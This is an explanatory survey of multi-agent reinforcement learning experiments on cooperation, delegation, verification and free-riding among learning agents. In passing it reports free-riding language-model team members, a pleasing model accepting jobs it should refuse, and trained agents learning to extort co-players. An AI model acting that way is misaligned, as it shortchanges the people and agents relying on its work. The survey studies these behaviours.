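# Cooperation and delegation learned by mixed groups of AI agents: the reinforcement learning experiments

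## Learning agents, delegated work and checking: the basic concepts

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is any system that observes and acts, and a trained agent also changes its behaviour in response to reward. It may be a simulated robot, a game player or, in much recent work, a language model. Researchers use the method to study groups whose members differ in skill, price or purpose, and whether they learn to cooperate, delegate tasks to one another and check the results.

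### Reward and the Markov game

A single agent learns in a loop. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings move to a new state and return a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, which is the rule (usually a neural network) that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training aims to maximize the total reward over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for a little less: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

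The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines it by five elements: the number of agents $N$, a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N, s')$ for each agent. Both functions depend on the joint action, meaning the actions all the agents take at once.

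In an example game, two robots stand beside a heavy crate. The game has two states, crate on the floor and crate on the shelf, and each robot can lift or wait. If both lift, the crate moves to the shelf and each robot receives 5. If only one lifts, the crate stays on the floor. A robot loses 1 whenever it lifts, so two robots that lift together net 4 each, and a robot that lifts alone nets −1.

### Why several learners are harder to train than one

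Suppose the other robot lifts with probability $p$. Counting only the current step, lifting gives an average reward of $5p - 1$ and waiting gives 0. Early in training, when both robots act at random and $p$ is 0.5, the average reward for lifting is 1.5. If the other robot drifts towards waiting and lifts only one time in ten, the same action in the same state gives an average of −0.5, because the other robot's policy has changed. Whether the pair ends up lifting or waiting can depend on chance changes in their policies early in training.

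When several agents learn at once, each agent's surroundings change as the others learn. Researchers call this non-stationarity or, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes, the moving target problem. These changes can continue indefinitely. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where one player leans towards paper, the other learns to favour scissors, the first adapts to that, and so on. The mathematical guarantees that a single learner will settle on a good policy no longer hold, because they assume fixed surroundings. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, agents that ignore each other's learning may never converge, yet they sometimes perform well enough.

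One partial remedy is to let agents learn at different speeds, so that the faster learner faces a partner whose behavior barely changes. Under a 2002 rule called Win or Learn Fast, an agent changes its policy slowly while winning and quickly while losing. Maisonhaute and colleagues report that two agents using this rule reached the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, where neither player can gain by changing only its own mix of moves, but that the same algorithm without the rule did not. Another partial remedy is to give agents more information during training than they will have when they act.

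The other difficulty is credit assignment, working out how much each agent or action contributed to a joint result. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two collectors on a grid that share every reward. One moves away from a resource it can see just as the other picks one up. Both receive +1, so the learning algorithm makes the first collector more likely to move away next time.

Larger groups make it harder to tell which agents earned a shared reward. In *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), four hunters share a reward for catching prey that any two of them can catch, so a hunter can be rewarded without helping. Measuring a hunter's contribution by how much the team reward would fall if it stood idle can miss real contributions. If three hunters close in on the prey, that fall is zero for each of them, even though the capture needed two. The paper's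 method instead rewards only hunters that had a prey in view just before the capture. This rule is a designer's guess about who helped, and it would still reward a hunter that only watched.

An agent is free-riding when it collects a share of the team reward while contributing little, and the literature calls such members lazy agents. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, observe that a team can solve its task without every member having learned to cooperate. A high team score is therefore weak evidence of cooperation unless someone also examines what each member does. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes free-riding as a persistent problem in teams of language models too.

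### Shared rewards and mixed motives

How severe each problem is depends on the reward functions. In a shared-reward game, all agents receive the same reward, $R_i = R_j$ for every pair, so no agent can raise its own return without raising everyone else's. Hidden credit is most severe in these games. In a fully competitive game, the rewards add up to a constant, so one side's gain is another's loss. All games in between are mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

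The crate example becomes such a case if either robot is strong enough to lift the crate alone. Suppose each robot gets 5 when the crate goes up, minus 1 if it did the lifting. A robot that waits while the other lifts gets 5, and the one that lifts gets 4, so each does better if the other lifts. If both wait, neither gets anything. The conflict disappears if each robot instead receives the sum of the two rewards. The conflict is sharpest in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by holding back but all of them lose if everyone does.

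*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) points out that the field's standard benchmarks have mostly been fully cooperative or strictly competitive, although supply chains, joint ventures and most other economic dealings are neither. Delegation between agents with different owners is also a mixed-motive game. When a single company trains all the agents on one team reward, they have no conflict of interest, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how agents with different owners would behave.

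### How agents can differ

*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the differences between agents into five kinds, one for each function in the model that can differ between agents.

| Kind of difference | Two agents differ if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | the same situation gives them different observations | one robot can read the label on the crate |
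| Response transition | the same events change their own states differently | one robot slips on a wet floor |
| Effect transition | the same action changes the rest of the world differently | one robot's lift moves the crate, the other's does not |
| Objective | the same events bring them different rewards | lifting costs one robot 1 and the other 3 |
| Policy | the same observation leads them to different actions | one lifts, the other waits |

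A single state or joint action in which the functions diverge is enough to count, and so is a difference in the sets of possible observations, states or actions where these enter the definition. That is a strict test, perhaps too strict. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares agents only after translating their labels into a common form, so that two identical robots whose sensors number the same readings differently need not count as different types. (Hu and colleagues also propose a measure of how far apart two agents are.)

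Training can produce differences in policy, while whoever set up the game determines the other differences, such as sensors, strength and reward functions. Two robots with the same body and the same reward may still learn different habits. The table has no separate rows for skill and price, the differences that matter most for delegation. For language models that nobody trains further, a difference in skill is a difference in policy, and a difference in price is included in the reward.

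### Delegation, step by step

Delegation means handing all or part of a task to another agent, which may do it well, badly or not at all. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define intelligent delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation" that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, sets out roles and limits, makes the intent clear and establishes trust between the parties. The paper proposes a framework and reports no training experiment. *AESP* (2026), a proposed economic protocol for AI agents, correctly describes the paper as conceptual, but *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) mistakenly calls it an empirical study.

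The coordinator, the agent that decides who does which part of the work, first divides the task. Tomašev and colleagues propose that it keep dividing until every piece can be checked in a suitable way, such as by running a set of tests on a piece of code. The coordinator then chooses a worker for each piece, weighing skill against price, speed and privacy. The worker must accept the job, and Tomašev and colleagues see a risk that a language model that tends to please will accept one it should refuse. While the work is under way, the coordinator can monitor it or wait for the result, and it can give the job to another worker if progress stalls.

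Next, the coordinator can check the result itself or pass it to a verifier, an agent that judges whether another agent's work is correct. Some computations allow a cryptographic proof that the program ran as claimed. The framework also allows a vote, with a reward for the agents that give the majority answer, though agents with the same blind spot would be rewarded for agreeing on a wrong answer. Payment or blame depends on the result of the check. If A delegates a job to B and B delegates part of it to C, B is responsible to A for C's work, and A must verify both B's own part and that B properly checked C's.

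According to the paper, trained systems covered little of this at the time. The paper singles out FeUdal Networks as a possible template for learned delegation. In this 2017 design, a manager network learns to set goals for a worker network inside one agent. The paper adds that such layered designs have no explicit way to handle a worker's failure, and that multi-agent systems lack ways to monitor agents and hold them to account.

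### When handing over pays

All these steps cost something. Tomašev and colleagues call the sum the delegation overhead and conclude that below a certain "complexity floor" an agent should just do the task itself. An invented example shows how the sums work. Agent A answers a question correctly 95% of the time at a cost of 10. Agent B is right 80% of the time at a cost of 1, and handing the question over costs another 1. If a right answer is worth $V$ and a wrong one nothing, A working alone earns $0.95V - 10$ on average, and delegating earns $0.80V - 2$. Delegating is better when

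$$V < \frac{10 - 1 - 1}{0.95 - 0.80} = \frac{8}{0.15} \approx 53.$$

A should delegate low-value questions to B and answer high-value ones itself. If the handover penalty were 5 instead of 1, the threshold would drop to about 27, and with a penalty above 9, delegating would never be worthwhile.

This calculation assumes that A knows how often B is right. If A wrongly believes that B is right 90% of the time, it will set the threshold at 160 and lose on every question worth between 53 and 160.

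Checking B's answers makes the biggest difference. Suppose a verifier catches every wrong answer at a cost of 1 per question, and A redoes the questions B got wrong. Redoing that fifth of the questions adds 2 to the average cost, bringing the total to 5. A final answer is wrong only when both agents fail, so at least 95% are right. This does better than A alone at every value of $V$, and better than unchecked delegation once $V$ passes 20, if not sooner. These gains depend on the verifier catching errors. A verifier that approved everything would add 1 to the cost and leave the accuracy at 80%.

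### Three questions for any experiment

A paper's summary often gives the wrong impression of which agents the researchers trained, which behaviour they built in, and who judged the work. An experiment similar to the invented example shows how.

In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) present delegation as a choice that agents make for themselves. However, in their tests on GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems, they trained only a central coordinator. The workers were the expensive Nemotron 3 Ultra, which answered about 96.7% of a held-out set of questions correctly, and two small Llama models, which answered 84.5% and 53.7% correctly. All three language models were frozen, meaning their policies did not change during training, so they could not learn to refuse a question or pass it on.

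The designers also fixed the routes between models. Ultra could answer a question or hand it to the better Llama model, which could hand it on to the weaker one. A right answer earned 1 point, each handover added 5% to the cost of solving, and three failed attempts at a question lost 1 point. Over the last 100 of 1,000 training episodes, each with 32 questions, the coordinator earned 27.6 points per episode, compared with 23.9 for sending every question to Ultra. Lower costs account for about 3 of those 3.7 extra points. Lu and colleagues then trained a second coordinator under looser rules, which let any worker pass a question to any other and let several answer at once. It had 189 combinations to choose from and earned 25.2, while the coordinator from the fixed chain earned 28.7 on the same questions. The fixed chain therefore probably explains part of the first coordinator's good result,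 though 189 options also take longer to learn than three.

Ultra marked every answer, including its own, against the reference solutions. The authors checked 200 of the marks by hand and agreed with all of them, so the self-marking is a smaller concern than the retries. The coordinator could try each question up to three times and moved on only after a right answer or a third miss, which gave it a nearly perfect check at no charge. Each model had answered each question once, in advance, and training reused the stored answers. Sending a question back to Ultra would therefore return the same mistake, but the coordinator could turn to another model. This is the most likely reason it got 98.2% of the questions right while Ultra alone got 97.1%. Outside the experiment, where no reference solutions exist, someone would have to supply that check and pay for it.

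## Cooperation among self-interested learners, from 2017

The coordinator that Lu and colleagues trained was the only learner in its group. An older line of experiments trains all the agents at once, each on its own reward, to see whether they learn to cooperate without anyone arranging it.

### Dilemmas that take time to play

The usual model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose between cooperating and defecting. Mutual cooperation pays each player $R$ and mutual defection pays $P$. A player who defects against a cooperator gets $T$, and the exploited cooperator gets $S$. A game with these four payoffs is a social dilemma when

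$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S.$$

Cooperation is then best for the pair, but each player has a reason to defect: greed if $T > R$ and fear of exploitation if $P > S$.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that real-life cooperation is seldom a single choice. An agent has to learn how to cooperate through many small moves, seeing only part of its environment, while it is still learning whether to cooperate. The researchers defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with cooperative and defecting policies whose long-run payoffs satisfy the same inequalities as in a matrix-game social dilemma. To test whether a game met this definition, they trained agents under different conditions, sorted the resulting policies by how aggressively or cooperatively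 the agents behaved, and played the policies against one another to estimate the four payoffs.

In the game Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and can step, turn, stand still or fire a beam. An apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a delay. Two hits from the beam take a player out of the game for a while. Firing earns no reward in itself, but removing the rival leaves the attacker alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents seldom fired where apples were plentiful, but fired often where apples were scarce or where a removed player stayed out for longer.

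A second game, Wolfpack, gives two hunters a larger reward if both are near the prey when one catches it. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of each skill, since hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A peaceful agent may therefore not have learned to fight yet, and its behaviour is poor evidence of how a more capable successor would act.

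### Cleanup, and why the river stays dirty

Cleanup became a standard game for this problem. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which five agents share an apple field and a body of water. Each agent sees a 15-by-15 window of the grid and earns a reward of 1 for every apple it eats. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the water, and they stop growing once it covers 40% of the water. Every episode begins just past that point, so nobody can eat until someone leaves the field and fires a cleaning beam at the waste. Agents can also fine each other, which subtracts 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's.

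In an invented example with four agents, cleaning takes 1 from the cleaner's reward and produces apples worth 3, which all four share equally. The cleaner gets back 0.75, so it is 0.25 worse off, while the group gains 2. If all four clean, each earns $4 \times 0.75 - 1 = 2$. If one of them stops, it earns $3 \times 0.75 = 2.25$ and the other three fall to 1.25. Cleaning leaves an agent 0.25 worse off whatever the others do, so a learner that follows its own reward gradually stops cleaning. Once all four have stopped, they earn nothing.

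In the real game, an agent that cleans the water gives up only the apples it could have eaten in that time. The apples it makes possible appear later and elsewhere, where others may reach them first. This adds a credit assignment problem, because the agent must connect firing a beam at waste with eating an apple many steps later. Hughes and colleagues confirmed experimentally that the game is a dilemma. They disabled the cleaning beam in some agents, gave the rest a small group reward so that they would clean, and compared the rewards each kind collected. As long as some agents cleaned, those that stayed in the field did better. Ordinary learners, each trained on its own apples with a standard algorithm, failed to reach a good outcome for the group.

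### Agents that dislike unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues then changed the agents' reward. They borrowed a formula from behavioural economics, where it describes people who dislike unequal outcomes:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

Here $r_i$ is what agent $i$ earned and $N$ is the number of agents. The $\alpha$ term penalizes the agent for earning less than others, and the $\beta$ term penalizes it for earning more. The paper compares these penalties to envy and guilt.

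In the four-agent example, guilt can make cleaning worthwhile, but only if other agents clean too. A free-rider is 1 ahead of each agent that cleans. If the three others clean, guilt subtracts $\beta$ from the free-rider's reward, so cleaning is better once $\beta$ exceeds 0.25. If only one other cleans, $\beta$ must exceed 0.75, and if nobody else does, guilt has no effect. In Cleanup itself, rewards arrive at different moments, so the agents compared running totals in which older rewards count for less, and each agent could see everyone's total.

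In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned steadily and the collective return was large. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because an envious agent can fine a free-rider but the fine does not make cleaning more attractive. In a companion game, Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never return to an area that agents have stripped bare, so agents must limit how much they pick. A single envious agent among five could keep the apples growing back by fining those that overharvested, but the fines destroyed a large part of the gains.

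Timing mattered a great deal. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. The built-in preference seems to have worked as an early warning, penalizing an agent straight away for behaviour whose real cost would come much later. So the agents did not learn fairness. The designers put it into the reward, and the agents learned a division of labour that satisfied it. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, which is why guilt had to be widespread in the group. (Later experiments tried payments between agents instead.)

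### Mixed and uniform groups

Hughes and colleagues treated the mix of preferences in a group as one more setting to choose. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, made it the object of study. They used social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how a person likes rewards to be divided between self and others. It takes the form of an angle. If agent $i$ earns $r_i$ and the others earn $\bar r_{-i}$ on average, the observed angle and the agent's adjusted reward are

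$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\bigl|\theta_i^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\bigr|,$$

where $\theta_i^{\text{SVO}}$ is the angle the agent prefers and $w$ sets how much the preference counts. An agent with a target of 0° wants to be the only one earning, one with 45° wants to earn as much as the others, and one with 90° wants all the reward to go to them. If an agent with a target of 45° earns 3 while the others average 1, the observed angle is about 18°, and it pays a penalty for the 27° gap.

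Each population had 30 agents, and five of them, chosen at random, played in each episode of 1,000 steps. McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations per game, in which all agents had the same angle, and 80 mixed populations, in which angles varied around a mean. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch that loses its last apple never regrows. The table gives the average collective return and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent takes everything.

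| Population | Mean angle | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
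| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists' total reward was high, but very unequally distributed. Every agent preferred that the others get the reward, but some had to collect it, so most served the group while a few specialized in eating, much like the free-riding that later appeared in teams of language models. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared median returns, which a few very high scores cannot inflate. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 for mixed populations and 4.2 for uniform ones. Both differences were statistically significant.

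This is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks, because the only mean angle that both kinds of population share is 45°, where Cleanup returns are close to zero for both. The large gains come at 60° and 75°, where McKee and colleagues trained no uniform populations. A uniform group at 75° might have done just as well, since its members would have some incentive to eat and so might avoid the altruists' deadlock. Comparing mixed groups with different spreads of angles is a more direct test. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread went with slightly higher median returns in groups with a high mean angle ($p = 0.030$ for the interaction). Cleanup showed no significant effect of this kind ($p = 0.30$). The tuning does not explain the mixed groups' lead, because McKee and colleagues chose $w$ to suit the uniform altruists.

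They also looked closely at one mixed population per game. The designers had set how generous each agent would be, but the agents had to learn what generosity required in each game. In Cleanup, agents with higher angles removed more waste and left for the river while there were still apples in view. In HarvestPatch, they kept further apart, which protected the patches.

### Pecking orders among identical agents

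Differences can also arise between agents that start with identical rewards and abilities. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six agents to play Chicken. In each episode the six split into random pairs, and each agent saw only its opponent's number before choosing to play hawk or dove. Two doves got 0 each, and two hawks lost 10 each. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk got 5 and the dove lost 2.

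If the opponent plays hawk with probability $q$, hawk earns $5 - 15q$ on average and dove earns $-2q$. Hawk is better when $q$ is below $5/13$, or about 0.38, and dove is better above that. A small early lean toward either move therefore reinforces itself until one agent in the pair always plays hawk and the other always plays dove. Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations, and in every one, all the pairs settled into this kind of relationship. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible hierarchies, and the 300 populations arrived at 248 different ones. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. The rest were linear rankings.

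The hierarchy depended on agents recognizing one another. The relationships gradually weakened as the researchers replaced the opponent's number with a random one in a growing share of episodes. The hierarchy could also persist after most of its members were replaced. When two trained agents were placed with four untrained ones, the relationships among the newcomers matched those of the original group with a median fidelity of 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The trained agents punished any newcomer that attacked above its rank, since a hawk that meets another hawk loses 10. A newcomer that both trained agents yielded to got into the habit of attacking, and probably attacked the other newcomers too.

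The experiment's design made some set of lopsided relationships almost inevitable, because every pair in the game has two stable outcomes, each the mirror image of the other, and the agents could recognize one another. The design left open which agent would come out on top and whether the relationships would tend to form a single ranking. It is debatable whether the result counts as cooperation. Everyone avoids costly fights, but the agent at the bottom loses 2 in every round, whereas two doves would have got 0 each.

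### Conventions that fail with strangers

The variety of hierarchies causes problems for any agent that changes groups. Suppose agent 3 from one population meets agent 5 from another with an unrelated hierarchy. The two agree about who yields in half of such meetings, both attack in a quarter, and both yield in the remaining quarter. Their average joint payoff falls from 3 to $0.5 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 20 = -3.5$, though each did well in its own population. Testing them within their own populations would not reveal this. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), a later study of mixed preferences, points out that agents that cannot cope with new partners in mixed-motive games miss opportunities to cooperate.

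The problem arises even when agents share every reward. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied it with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then plate and deliver the soup, for which both receive 20 points. Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, had produced programs that beat human experts at Go. Carroll and colleagues argue that this success does not carry over to cooperation, because a human opponent's mistake only helps the machine, but a human partner's mistake hurts both players if the machine counted on perfect play. Agents that train together can also settle on signals nobody else understands. In the card game Hanabi, trained agents used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

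Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchen layouts, divided them into two sets, and trained a network on each set to imitate human play. They used one imitator as a training partner and held out the other for the test, as a stand-in for a human player. The self-play agents scored very well with themselves but far worse with the stand-in, where they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. An agent trained with the first imitator did much better with the stand-in. Another agent, trained directly with the stand-in, also scored well above the self-play agents with that partner, so human clumsiness cannot explain the whole gap.

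In games with real people, the agent trained on human data beat the self-play agents in most layouts, significantly in some, but by a smaller margin than in simulation. The imitators predicted real players rather poorly, which makes the result more encouraging in one respect, because training with even a crude model of human partners worked better than training without one.

The benefit of training with many different partners depends on how those partners differ. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a failure of fictitious co-play, a method that first builds a pool of partners by self-play and then trains one agent with all of them. In a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, every partner in the pool cooks onion soup, so the partners differ in technique but not in goals. When the trained agent works with a person who prefers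 tomatoes, it spoils the tomato soup.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi, which trains an agent on conventions chosen because they work badly with one another. In one Overcooked layout, pairs that included an expert human had an average score of 3.25, and CoMeDi was the only method to exceed that score with human partners ($p = 0.045$). The ordinary self-play convention was the best match for only half of the moments when the right move depended on the convention in use.

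*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners during training. Across the five original layouts, its agents scored higher with imitation-trained human stand-ins than agents from earlier methods did. In the 2019 study, scores with stand-ins overstated how well the trained agents played with people, so games with people remain the better evidence. The studies that include such games are small, with 40 people in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) and 73 in the 2026 study.

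### Melting Pot: a standard test with unfamiliar partners

Overcooked has two players and one shared reward. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, extended the test with strangers to groups of up to 16 and to games of every kind, from pure cooperation to open competition, with Cleanup among them. Researchers may train their agents in a game's physical world, called the substrate, for as long as they like. For the test, some of the players come from a background population that the agents under test, called focal agents, have never met. The organizers train these strangers in advance and keep them out of everyone's training, much as the makers of an image-recognition benchmark hold back the test pictures. The score is the average return of the focal agents alone,

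$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i],$$

where $m$ is the number of focal players.

A maker of self-driving cars cannot know whether its cars will be a minority or a majority on the road, and the protocol tests both situations. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber strangers, and the protocol tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, strangers are the majority, and the focal agents have to adapt to their conventions without further training. Another test uses copies of a single policy for all the players. In Cleanup, an agent that only eats apples may do well when others clean, but a group made up entirely of such agents would get no reward.

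The protocol deliberately penalizes a fixed division of labour. The organizers draw each focal player independently from the trained population. If a team of five had learned that one member cleans and the other four harvest, five independent draws would contain no cleaner about 33% of the time ($0.8^5$). Agents do well only if they can notice which role is missing and take it on during the game. This suits the study of open groups, where members come and go. It is less informative about a company's fixed team of specialists, where a permanent cleaner might work well.

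In one early result, policies trained to maximize the collective reward often coped less well with unfamiliar agents than policies trained on individual reward. A shared reward can make a group cooperate by adapting its members closely to one another, which makes it harder for them to work with agents outside the group.

The first version of Melting Pot had more than 80 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the protocol. According to *marl-jax* (2023), a software framework for training such agents, the newer suite has 50 environments and over 256 scenarios. But the strangers are still trained programs, and a good score shows that an agent can handle the kinds of stranger the organizers thought of.

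### Training against varied co-players

Varied partners can also change whether self-interested agents cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each per round and two defectors get 0. A defector facing a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Each learner was a small recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier rounds.

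A learner played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner was not told which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to work that out from the moves.

The learners came to cooperate with one another. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from training, the learners ended in mutual defection. They also defected when they played the same varied opponents but were told at the start who each opponent was. Variety alone was therefore not enough, and the learners had to work out during the game whom they were facing. Weis and colleagues tested two training algorithms. One first learns to predict games and then plans with its predictions, and removing the fixed strategies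 also changed the data for its preliminary training. The result was the same with the other, a standard algorithm without this complication.

The proposed explanation is that an agent that has learned to adapt within a game can be extorted. If its opponent cooperates 60% of the time after the agent cooperates, and never after the agent defects, then steady defection earns the agent 0 per round and steady cooperation earns it $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.2$. An adaptive agent will therefore cooperate, and the extorter will earn $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$ per round.

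Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages. They trained an agent against the fixed strategies alone, and it learned to adapt to each of them within a game. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. Then they paired two extorters and let both keep learning. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within the game, and further training strengthened this behaviour. With the standard algorithm, this last stage was unstable, and some runs fell back into mutual defection.

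The agents have no built-in guilt or generosity, and in that respect the result goes further than those of 2018 and 2020. But the designers chose the mixture of opponents, and that mixture determined the outcome in this experiment. The result also depends on the agents playing many rounds, which gives each time to respond to the other, whereas delegated work is often a single job between parties that may never meet again.

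Earlier methods reached cooperation by having an agent anticipate how its partner would learn. Some calculated the partner's next learning step directly, and others rewarded an agent over many such steps. According to Weis and colleagues, both approaches had been applied to language models by 2025, the first in *Learning robust social strategies with large language models* and the second in *Opponent shaping in LLM agents*. They argue that neither approach is necessary, because language models already adapt to what they read within a conversation, and that ordinary reinforcement learning with varied partners should be enough. Their own evidence comes from small networks that had two possible moves and trained together. The reported experiments do not pair learners from separate training runs, which is the kind of pairing in which the Overcooked agents failed.

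## Agents that learn to assign and pay for work, from 2018

In all these games, each agent decided for itself what to do. Handing a task to another agent is an older idea, and its first versions followed hand-written rules. In the Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a computer announces a task to the others, and those able to do it send bids. The first computer awards the contract to the best bidder, which may contract out parts of the job in the same way. The designer decides in advance how the computers prepare and rank bids, and none of them learns. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, added learning. In its hierarchy, managers set tasks for sub-managers and reward them for carrying out those tasks, even when a task was badly chosen and the managers themselves earn nothing. A sub-manager can therefore learn to do its tasks while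 its manager is still learning which tasks to set. But all the levels belong to one learner finding its way through a maze, and a sub-manager has no preferences of its own and cannot set a price or refuse a task.

### A coordinator for workers with their own preferences

Shu and Tian (2018), in *M3RL*, trained a coordinator for workers that do not automatically do as it asks. (The name is short for mind-aware multi-agent management reinforcement learning.) Each worker has skills, which determine the goals it can reach, and preferences, which determine the goals it pursues if nobody pays it. The two need not match, and the coordinator sees neither. It can watch the workers move, and it can offer each of them a contract consisting of a goal and a bonus for reaching it. If worker $i$ reaches goal $g$, its reward is

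$$r_{ig} = \begin{cases} u_{ig} + b_i & \text{if } g \text{ is the goal in its contract,} \\ u_{ig} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $u_{ig}$ is the value the worker places on the goal and $b_i$ is the bonus. The coordinator's reward at each step is

$$r = \sum_{i} \left(v_{g_i} - b_i\right),$$

where the sum covers only the workers that have just reached the goal $g_i$ in their contract, and $v_{g_i}$ is what that goal is worth to the coordinator. Work done outside a contract earns it nothing.

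A worker pursues the goal with the highest sum of $u$ and bonus, even if it cannot reach that goal. Some workers therefore sign contracts they cannot fulfil. The coordinator pays no bonus when a worker fails, but it loses the worker's time.

In Resource Collection, the simpler of the two games, ten resources of four types lie on a map. Every worker can find all of them but can dig out only some types. A worker values its favourite type at 1 and the others at 0. The coordinator earns 3 for each resource collected under contract, minus a bonus of 1 or 2. If a worker can dig its favourite type, a bonus of 1 is enough, and the coordinator keeps 2. If it can only dig a type it does not care for, a bonus of 1 just equals the value it places on its favourite, so the coordinator has to pay 2 to be sure of its help, and keeps 1. A coordinator that always paid 2 would get the work done but would halve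 its profit on workers that can dig their favourite type. In the hardest of the three settings, each worker can dig only one type and its favourite changes at random every episode, so the coordinator cannot infer its current preference from past episodes.

In the second game, Crafting, workers gather raw materials, make intermediate items and combine these into top-level items. The coordinator earns 10 for each top-level item and nothing for the earlier steps, so it must pay for several steps before it receives any reward. Early in training, it therefore has mostly expenses and may learn not to hire anyone. To prevent this, Shu and Tian left the payments out of the learning updates during a warm-up period, which they compare to a loan.

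To tell the workers apart, the coordinator keeps a performance history for each of them. For every goal, bonus and number of steps $t$, the history holds an estimate $\rho$ of the chance that the worker reaches the goal within $t$ steps of signing. When a contract ends, the estimate changes to

$$\rho \leftarrow 0.9\rho + 0.1x,$$

where $x$ is 1 if the worker reached the goal and 0 if it did not. All estimates start at zero, so three successes in a row take one to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.27, and a worker that never fails needs 22 successes to reach 0.9. Another part of the coordinator's network learns to predict each worker's next move, which helps it work out the goal the worker is pursuing at that moment.

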